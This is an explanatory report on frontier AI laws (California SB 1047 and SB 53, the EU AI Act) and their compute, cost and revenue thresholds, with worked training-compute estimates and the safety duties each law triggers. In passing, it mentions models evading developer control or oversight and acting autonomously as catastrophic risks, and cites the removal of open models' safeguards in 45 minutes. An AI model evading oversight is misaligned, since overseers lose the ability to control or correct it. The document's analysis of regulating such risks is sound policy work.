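# Single-threshold frontier AI laws and the duties they trigger

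## Compute, cost and revenue as legal thresholds

Frontier AI laws place safety obligations on the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those that run ChatGPT. Most legislators have applied these laws to companies that exceed a set threshold for the computation used to train a model, the cost of training it, or yearly revenue.

Five measures follow this pattern. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. California later passed SB 53, New York passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois passed SB 315. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its own numerical threshold in its chapter on general-purpose models.

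Four terms help in comparing these laws. The *trigger line* is the number that determines whether a law's duties apply. The *set of duties* is all the duties that take effect together when a developer crosses that line, such as publishing a safety policy, testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. *Developer discretion* is the developer's freedom under the statutes to define some terms, choose some tests and judge some risks for itself, so crossing the line seldom settles in detail what it must do. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A test result can be part of that evidence, but the developer still has to argue from it that release is acceptable.

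"Single threshold" is a simplification. SB 1047 combined compute with cost, and SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act combine compute with revenue. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can classify a model that falls below the threshold, and a company whose model is above it can argue that the model does not belong in the class. In all of these laws, however, one classification triggers a group of obligations.

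### Why legislators use a number

Thresholds are common in regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Newsom's request, defines one as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and increases scrutiny of anyone above it. The Federal Reserve more closely supervises American banks with $250 billion or more in assets. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from certain federal recordkeeping rules.

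To regulate dangerous AI capabilities directly, such as the ability to help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, a legislator would have to specify which capability, on which test, at what score, and experts do not agree on the answers. The working group also points out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and usually does so for its own budget, but can evaluate a model only once it exists and observe its effects on society only after release. Some duties, such as protecting a model from theft during training, have to start earlier, so a company needs to know beforehand that they apply.

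The American executive order of October 2023 used a compute threshold in place of a missing definition. One provision (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to determine the technical conditions under which a large model might be useful for malicious hacking. Until the Secretary did so, a model qualified if it required more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and was trained on a computing cluster above a certain size.

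Executive Order 14409, a federal order of June 2026, instead calls for classified tests of cyber capability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". It asks companies to submit those models for voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier models" and leaves the definition to agencies. A developer could not tell from the order's text whether its model was covered, though it usually can with a compute threshold.

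Numbers are also easier for outsiders to check, at least in principle, because a data center operator can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing compute rules rely on figures the developers report themselves. The California working group saw a danger in self-reporting, citing an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and very few concluded that it did.

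### How to count training compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. It differs from chip speed, which is measured in operations per second.

A language model consists of parameters, numerical values that training adjusts. Its training text comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the computer first runs the model forward to predict what comes next, at a cost of roughly two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). It then runs backward through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

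training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25, which matches Meta's own figure. The result is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and well under half of the American threshold of 10^26. On compute alone, EU law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not treat it as a frontier model.

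The formula is a good approximation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the formula's result for the same Llama model with a detailed count that accounted for the length of the training texts. The detailed count was 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent.

Two other models illustrate the scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Trinity Large, an open model listed in *UberWeb* (2026), has a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token. The convention is to count only that fraction.

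| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of EU line | Share of American line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3% | 0.3% |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion (of 400 billion) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 13% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |

If regulators counted all 400 billion of Trinity Large's parameters rather than only the active ones, the estimate of its training compute would rise to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. The lower estimate is still the right one because the idle parameters require no computation.

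A second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and the share of top speed that the chips reached. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations per second. Erben and colleagues put typical utilization between 20 and 60 percent. At 40 percent, Meta's cluster would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which fits the usual length of a large training run. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulators because it reveals less about a model's design, and they suggest asking developers for both figures so that officials can compare them. When analysts have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods' estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. Outsiders can therefore be confident that GPT-3 is below a threshold, but they often cannot tell which side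 of a threshold a model is on when it is close.

Whether a model crosses a compute threshold also depends on which computing is counted. Developers first train a model on a large body of text (pre-training) and then refine it with further training on instructions, examples and feedback (post-training). Some researchers would count only pre-training, while a recital of the AI Act also mentions fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The choice once made little difference, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20 percent of its R1 model's compute for post-training, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. With that split, a model with 9 × 10^24 operations of pre-training would fall below the EU threshold if only pre-training counted, but above it, at about 1.1 × 10^25, if post-training counted too.

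### What cost and revenue measure

A compute threshold measures a model's scale and a cost threshold measures the developer's spending, but the two are closely related because computing is a large part of that spending. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that renting enough chips for 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. Those figures assume a low rental price and leave out salaries and experiments.

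The amount of computing that a dollar buys from AI chips had been doubling roughly every two years, so a fixed compute threshold becomes cheaper to reach and covers smaller companies over time, while developers can train a larger model each year without crossing a fixed dollar threshold. Where a law requires a developer to cross both, the dollar threshold will eventually be the harder one to reach. Cost is also more open to dispute, because a company that owns its chips and one that rents them may report quite different sums for the same training run. The California working group considered monetary cost difficult to calibrate across developers for a law of this kind.

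Revenue indicates whether a company can afford lawyers, auditors and a safety team, but it doesn't measure anything about the company's models. Its practical advantage is that it is already in the accounts. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both set the revenue threshold at $500 million a year.

The California working group was wary of measures of company size. It argued that a small firm can build an influential and risky model, citing DeepSeek, and that a huge firm in another industry may only be trying AI out. Requiring a company to meet both a revenue and a compute threshold addresses the second concern, since a supermarket chain that never trains a large model stays out of scope whatever its revenue. But a company with modest revenue and a very powerful model still escapes any duties that depend on revenue. Legislators who choose a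 combined threshold accept this gap in order to spare start-ups.

### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The American figure dates from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Companies planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model do harm. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The general threshold was aimed at future models. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no developer that had officially reported a model above it.

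European lawmakers originally designed the AI Act around the uses of AI, such as hiring or credit scoring, regardless of the underlying technology. ChatGPT appeared while they were still negotiating, and they added a parallel regime for general-purpose models that included compute thresholds, according to the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025). Erben and colleagues think the negotiators probably chose 10^25 FLOP to capture the most advanced models of the time. GPT-4 was probably already above that threshold.

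The US threshold was above the training compute of the leading models, while the EU threshold was low enough to cover them. The tenfold gap between the two is smaller than it sounds, because training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year, or tenfold in about 20 months. According to Rijo, the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above the EU threshold by June 2025.

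President Trump revoked the Biden order on January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), but California and New York wrote its 10^26 threshold into their own statutes. There it determines who must comply with standing safety legislation, a more consequential use than the original federal one, which was to trigger a reporting duty.

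### The original case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, published the fullest early defense of compute thresholds in 2024. Later legislators adopted the thresholds but not always the limits that came with them.

The argument starts from scaling laws, which relate the size of a training run to the quality of the resulting model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted a curve in which a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.057, so ten times the compute lowers loss by about 12 percent. Models with lower loss also tended to do better at practical tasks. Heim and Koessler reasoned that a more capable model can do more damage if misused, and also when it fails, because more people rely on it.

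Supporters of compute thresholds argue that compute is hard to manipulate. A developer could train a model to do poorly on one test without weakening its other abilities, but a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. They also argue that a high threshold exempts universities and small firms, because large training runs are expensive.

Heim and Koessler called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability and capability predicts risk, but each link is loose. They therefore argued that crossing a compute threshold should oblige a company to notify the government, test its model and assess the risks. The results of the tests and assessment should then determine which protective measures the company must keep, and a company that had taken precautions early should be free to drop them if the tests showed no need. They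 thought the executive order and the AI Act mostly fitted this scheme, but they had doubts about the AI Act's duties to reduce risks and secure the model. They hoped later guidance would tie those duties to test results instead of to compute alone.

Part of the case for compute thresholds rested on conditions that have since changed. In 2024 post-training usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that the link between pre-training compute and capability had already weakened, partly because newer models gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question. They still considered compute the best measure available before release, and advised raising the EU threshold to 10^26. The California working group accepted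 compute as an easy first screen but advised against using it alone. *Beyond Training* (2026) goes further and argues that with enough compute at the time of use, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24, far below every general-purpose threshold in these laws.

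## California SB 1047: a compute and cost line with a duty of reasonable care

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to guard against catastrophes that future AI models might cause or help someone cause. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Assembly passed the final text on August 28, 2024, and the Senate approved it the next day by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Wiener's office. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later, so its duties never took effect. The bill combined a precise compute and cost threshold with an open-ended duty of reasonable care, and much of the dispute concerned one or the other.

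### Which models the bill covered

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that went to the governor defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and cost more than $100 million in computing.

The cost condition counted only computing, not salaries or data. The developer had to value the computing at average market prices for cloud compute at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", rather than at the price it actually paid. A company that owned its chips and a company that rented them would therefore use the same measure, which removed one of the usual difficulties with cost thresholds. But the bill named no price index, and cloud prices vary with the type of chip and the length of the contract, so developers had some discretion in deciding whether a model met the threshold.

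The bill had no revenue condition. It covered a start-up with no sales and a $150 million training run, but not a very profitable company that trained only smaller models.

A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new data. If it fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, it became the developer of a new covered model. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no obligations as a developer, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, an account from one of the sponsoring groups. Wiener added this cost threshold to protect people who adapt open models, whose developers publish the parameters for others to download and modify.

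Supporters understood that the original developer would remain responsible for copies that others had cheaply modified, but the bill's wording was less clear. Its definition of a "covered model derivative" included copies whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, it left out a copy fine-tuned for $50,000. This gap could have mattered because a little fine-tuning can greatly change a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) compared the 13 trillion tokens of text used to train GPT-4, according to leaked figures, with OpenAI's guidance that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety against everything a fine-tuner might do below the threshold.

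The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described a March 2024 version of the bill that had no cost condition. It covered any model above 10^26 operations and any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform about as well on common benchmarks. The second test would still have covered a developer that matched the largest models with less computing. By June, the bill had dropped the benchmark test and added the cost condition.

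Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) says the cost condition was meant to keep small companies out of scope as computing got cheaper. The condition also gave the sponsors a reply to critics such as the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who warned of harm to "budding coders and entrepreneurs". The sponsors could say that the bill did not cover anyone spending less than $100 million on a training run.

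### What happens when computing gets cheaper

Whether a model over the compute threshold is also over the cost threshold depends on the price of chip time. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is about what an Nvidia H100 achieves at 40 percent of its top speed. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million. At that price, any model over the compute threshold is also over the cost threshold, so who is covered depends only on compute.

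At $1 per chip-hour the same run costs about $69 million, so the model is no longer covered. To reach $100 million at that price, a developer has to buy 100 million chip-hours, enough for 1.44 × 10^26 operations. The cost condition is now the binding one, and it raises the effective compute threshold by 44 percent without a legislative vote.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Condition that decides | Smallest run covered |
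|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | Compute | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | Both | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | Cost | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | Cost | 2.9 × 10^26 |

For a training run that cost close to $100 million, the developer's own estimate of the average price of compute could determine whether the bill's duties applied. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $97 million at $1.40 per chip-hour and about $104 million at $1.50. A developer with a defensible argument for the lower price would have had no duties.

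The compute and cost thresholds were already close in 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) treated $100 million and 10^26 operations as roughly equivalent that July. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, cited an estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older A100 chips. On Clark's lower figure, the cost condition would have been binding from the start. Mowshowitz objected that the law would now grow weaker over time instead of stricter, since models just below the line would become more powerful each year.

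At $2 per chip-hour, fine-tuning a model with 3 × 10^25 operations costs about $42 million, about four times the $10 million cost threshold, so the compute threshold is harder to reach. The cost threshold would become the harder one only if the price fell below about 48 cents per chip-hour.

From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency was to reset both compute figures every year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. It had to consider the amount of computing used to train models that looked likely to cause serious harm, as well as any similar federal thresholds. Only the legislature could change the dollar figures, apart from automatic increases with California's consumer price index. Once the cost condition was the stricter of the two, the agency could therefore narrow the bill's scope by raising the compute figure, but could not widen it by lowering the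 figure. For example, if regulators had decided in 2028 that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations were dangerous and lowered the compute threshold to match, the cost condition would still have excluded such a model, because training it costs about $35 million at $1 per chip-hour. The Assembly committee foresaw this problem in June 2024 and said that solving it might require new legislation.

The bill covered no model that existed at the time. The committee estimated that the most advanced models were at about a tenth of the compute threshold, while Foley & Lardner estimated that the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, was at about half the threshold.

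### What a developer had to do before training

The duties all referred to "critical harm", which the bill defined narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. The bill did not define how many casualties were "mass casualties", and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

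Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning sophisticated and well-funded attackers. The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown of training and the model. Li had argued that this "kill switch" would end open-source AI, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The final text excluded copies outside the developer's control.

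The third duty was to write and follow a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care, a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions for a shutdown. It also had to explain how the tests accounted for later modifications to the model. Its requirements had to be objective and specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them.

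The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a copy. It could black out passages to protect trade secrets, public safety or legally confidential information, but the Attorney General could demand the full version.

The bill also placed duties on data center operators. Anyone running a cluster with fast internal networking and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to identify customers who used enough computing to train a covered model and assess whether they intended to train one. Operators also had to be able to shut down those customers' computing. A cluster of that size, running at full theoretical speed, would complete 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

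### What it had to do before and after release

Once the model existed, the developer had to assess whether it could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer had to record its tests and their results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure. It also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to make sure people could trace the model's actions back to the model.

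If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it internally only for training, evaluation or legal compliance. A company that wanted to use a new model to write software for itself had to complete the assessment first, even if it had no plans to sell access.

The remaining duties recurred for as long as the model stayed in use:

- From 2026, the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report with any permitted redactions.
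- The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The first was due within 30 days of first use or release. It had to estimate the harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would not prevent them.
- The developer had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it. An incident meant an event, such as theft of the model or unrequested autonomous behavior, that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

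The bill also protected employees who reported violations or dangerous models to the state.

A court could fine the developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For the $139 million run above, the maximum fines would be about $14 million and $42 million. Both are far below the $500 million that defines a critical harm, but the Attorney General could also seek monetary and punitive damages, which had no such cap.

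Supporters and critics disagreed about what the state could do before anyone was hurt. The enrolled text allowed a civil action for any violation and listed injunctions, or court orders to do or stop something, among the remedies. It reserved only the large fines for cases where critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Brookings overstated this limit when it wrote that the Attorney General could sue only in such cases. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) gives the example of a court ordering a developer to fix a glaring vulnerability before it continued to sell the model. Calvin adds that the state would have had to meet a high standard, because California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

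### How a court would judge reasonable care

The bill specified the documents a developer had to produce in much more detail than how safe the model had to be. It prescribed no particular tests or passing scores. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which supporters circulated, emphasizes that developers could decide how to secure a model or shut it down. The summary defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which gives engineers little practical guidance.

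Reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, is the care that a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances. Someone who takes less can owe damages for the resulting harm. A driver who speeds through a stop sign at night with the headlights off fails this standard, whatever the driver believed about the danger. The standard does not require anyone to prevent every accident. Mowshowitz points out in *Guide to SB 1047* that it involves weighing the cost of a precaution against its benefit, and that judges and juries ultimately decide what it means in each case.

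California already imposed a similar duty on everyone. Its Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. An AI company whose carelessness contributed to a disaster could have faced a lawsuit with or without SB 1047. The bill added a list of considerations for deciding whether a developer had been careful, in section 22606(b):

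1. the quality of its safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully it carried the protocol out;
3. whether the protocol, as written and as practiced, was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models;
4. how rigorously it investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm.

All four were "relevant but not conclusive".

A hypothetical case shows how the factors would work together. A developer tests a covered model with its own staff, concludes that it would give little help to someone attacking a power grid, and releases it. Two competitors with similar models had hired outside specialists to try the same attacks, and both had found and fixed serious problems. An attacker later gets past the first developer's safeguards and causes $600 million of damage to a grid. The developer can show that it wrote a protocol and followed every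 step, which helps it on the second factor. The third factor counts against it because its competitors' testing was better. It might answer that outside testing was not yet standard practice, or that the attacker would have succeeded without the model. The court would have to weigh those answers, and the bill does not dictate the result.

A company could not protect itself by writing an undemanding protocol and following it perfectly, since the court would consider the protocol's quality as well as the company's compliance. An ambitious protocol that staff ignored would be evidence against the company. Comparing the company with its peers would make the standard stricter as practice improved. The comparison would be less useful if every leading developer were equally lax, although the first and fourth factors did not depend on what others did.

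Open models would have been a difficult case. Brookings cites work in which people removed the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might have decided that a developer who published a dangerous model, knowing how easily others could remove its safeguards, had not taken reasonable care. It might well have reached the same verdict under existing negligence law.

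The developer therefore made the first judgment about risk, and a court might review it much later. One critic quoted by SC Media asked who would evaluate reasonable care in the meantime. Auditors would do part of this, since they had to check compliance with the bill's requirements, including those that mentioned reasonable care, under binding rules from the Government Operations Agency. In August 2024, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that this arrangement worried it. Anthropic thought it could produce good auditing standards, but that if it was poorly implemented, audits could miss the core safety questions.

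The documents the bill required would have supplied much of the material for a safety case, since the developer would have had to test the model, explain its protections and estimate the risk that they would fail. But the developer could have decided that the remaining risk was reasonable and released the model without submitting an argument to a regulator for approval.

### Why "reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care"

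Earlier drafts required more confidence from developers. Under the March version, a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model would have a hazardous capability. If it could, and certified this under penalty of perjury, it was exempt from most of the other duties. A later draft on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex replaced that phrase with "provide reasonable assurance" and called the exemption a "limited duty exemption".

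The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly committee agreed that the timing was confusing and removed the exemption in June. Its second reason, which is closer to the theory behind a single threshold, was that it made little sense to exempt some large models entirely if the bill was based on the assumption that models above a certain size were inherently risky.

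The protocol still had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Opponents described this as a demand to prove a model safe in every possible use, which Brookings calls a misrepresentation because the draft expressly said that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. A developer could still fairly ask how much assurance short of certainty would be enough.

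Anthropic (2024) raised a more practical objection in a July letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The state could have sought large penalties because it thought a company's tests gave too little assurance, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which tests worked. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and applying that policy to a product launch for the first time had still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic proposed letting companies decide what went into their protocols. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of a company's protocol as one factor in judging whether it had taken reasonable care.

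Wiener adopted part of this in amendments announced on August 15. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout and added the list of factors. Calvin's explanation for the new standard is that models can behave unexpectedly, no developer can foresee every harm, and reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. The amendments also limited the large fines to cases of harm or imminent risk, removed the perjury provision, and dropped a planned Frontier Model Division, which would have supervised developers.

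"Reasonable assurance" concerns what the developer can show about the model, while "reasonable care" concerns how the developer behaved. A company might use the best tests available and still be unable to tell whether its model could help design a pathogen. It would struggle to give reasonable assurance, but it might well have taken reasonable care in its testing. The ban on release at unreasonable risk would still apply, so the company could not ignore the uncertainty just because it had made an effort. Brookings judged that the change probably meant less rigor on safety and more legal certainty, because courts can draw on centuries of negligence cases but few cases on "reasonable assurance" of this kind.

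The bill did not adopt all the changes Anthropic wanted. It kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, which Anthropic had proposed extending to 15 days, and the rules for data centers. Anthropic nevertheless told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain of this.

### Newsom's veto and the sponsors' reply

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for regulation. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, wanted "severe consequences for bad actors", and thought a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected to the bill's criteria for which models it covered.

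Newsom objected that cost and computing are poor guides to danger. Smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill's strict standards applied to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it was deployed in a high-risk setting, used for critical decisions or given sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

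The argument about size had some merit against this bill. The bill let an agency update the compute figures, but the cost condition was fixed, so the agency could never bring in a cheap model, however dangerous. The abandoned benchmark test would have solved at least part of this problem by covering smaller models that performed as well as the large ones.

The argument about use is weaker for the harms that the bill addressed. Knowing that a hospital or bank uses a model helps a regulator guard against bad medical or lending decisions. It helps much less against someone who uses an ordinary chatbot account to plan an attack on a water system, because that danger comes from what the model can do for any user. Newsom was right that the duties applied to a large model even if its main purpose was mundane. But the developer had to assess the model as a whole and did not need separate approval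 for each function.

Wiener replied that nobody can enforce AI companies' voluntary safety promises, and that such promises "rarely work out well for the public". In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and regretted that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while there was time to amend the text. Calvin called the veto a "dangerous gamble" with public safety. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of a wealthy technology industry.

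None of these statements directly addressed the point about smaller models. Mowshowitz did in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, but refused to believe it was Newsom's real reason, arguing that a bill covering smaller developers would have met more opposition and been more likely to fail. That is politically plausible, since the sponsors had added the $100 million condition to reassure those developers. But it does not answer the objection, which holds whatever Newsom's motives were.

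Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted outside experts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their work led to the California report on frontier AI policy. Wiener said he looked forward to working with the experts, and in 2025 he introduced a narrower successor, SB 53.

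## California SB 53: publish a safety framework and comply with it

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was Senator Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the full text.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's figure of 10^26 operations but attached much lighter duties to it. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the act, and comply with it. The act has no duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, no yearly audit and no shutdown requirement. Legislators wrote in the opening findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking "due care", but no operative section requires it.

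Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of three things:

- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
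- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's figure of 50 people is clearer than SB 1047's undefined "mass casualties", but its list of incidents is narrower. For example, SB 1047 covered an attack on a power grid by a person directing a model step by step, but SB 53's definition apparently does not, because the model would not be acting without oversight.

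### Two thresholds and two sets of duties

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a general-purpose model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

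The revenue does not have to come from AI, so a small lab owned by a supermarket chain would have to count the chain's sales. An independent lab with revenue of $450 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would have only the lighter duties until January 1, 2028, however powerful its models were. The act has no cost condition, so cheaper computing cannot narrow its scope as it could have narrowed SB 1047's.

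| Subject | Every frontier developer | Added for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish, implement and comply with one; review it every year; publish material changes with reasons within 30 days |
| Release of a new or substantially modified model | Publish a basic transparency report | Add summaries of the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework |
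| Internal use of models | No duty | Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | Make none about implementing or complying with the framework |
| Incidents | Report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No further duty |
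| Employees | Do not silence or punish safety staff who report dangers or violations; tell them their rights | Provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported |
| Fines under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic transparency report would fit on one page. It lists the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A reader can't judge from this how dangerous the model is. A developer can include the information in a longer document such as a system card, the technical report that AI companies often publish with a new model.

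Smaller frontier developers have duties but face no fines for breaking them, because the penalty section applies only to large ones. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue either kind of company. The state might also try to use California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices in general, but the act does not mention this option. For a well-funded lab with little revenue, enforcement of the incident-reporting and honesty rules is therefore weaker than the table suggests.

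The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer outside the safety staff who notices a violation must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

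### The ten subjects of a safety framework

Section 22757.12(a) requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, but lets the company decide the substance of each approach.

1. **Standards.** The developer explains how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The act does not name any standard.
2. **Capability thresholds.** It explains how it defines and assesses the level of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It chooses the abilities, the tests and the scores.
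3. **Mitigations.** It explains which protections it applies in light of those assessments. The act prescribes none.
4. **Release decisions.** It explains how it reviews the assessments and protections when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The act does not define "extensively" or require anyone in particular to sign off.
5. **Outside assessors.** It explains how it uses third parties to assess risks and protections. It can decide whom to hire, what access to give them and how long they get.
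6. **Updates.** It explains when it revises the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.
7. **Security.** It explains how it protects the parameters of unreleased models against theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. SB 1047 required protection against well-funded attackers, but SB 53 sets no such level.
8. **Incidents.** It explains how it identifies critical safety incidents and responds to them.
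9. **Internal governance.** It explains how it makes sure that its staff follow all these processes.
10. **Internal use.** It explains how it assesses and manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

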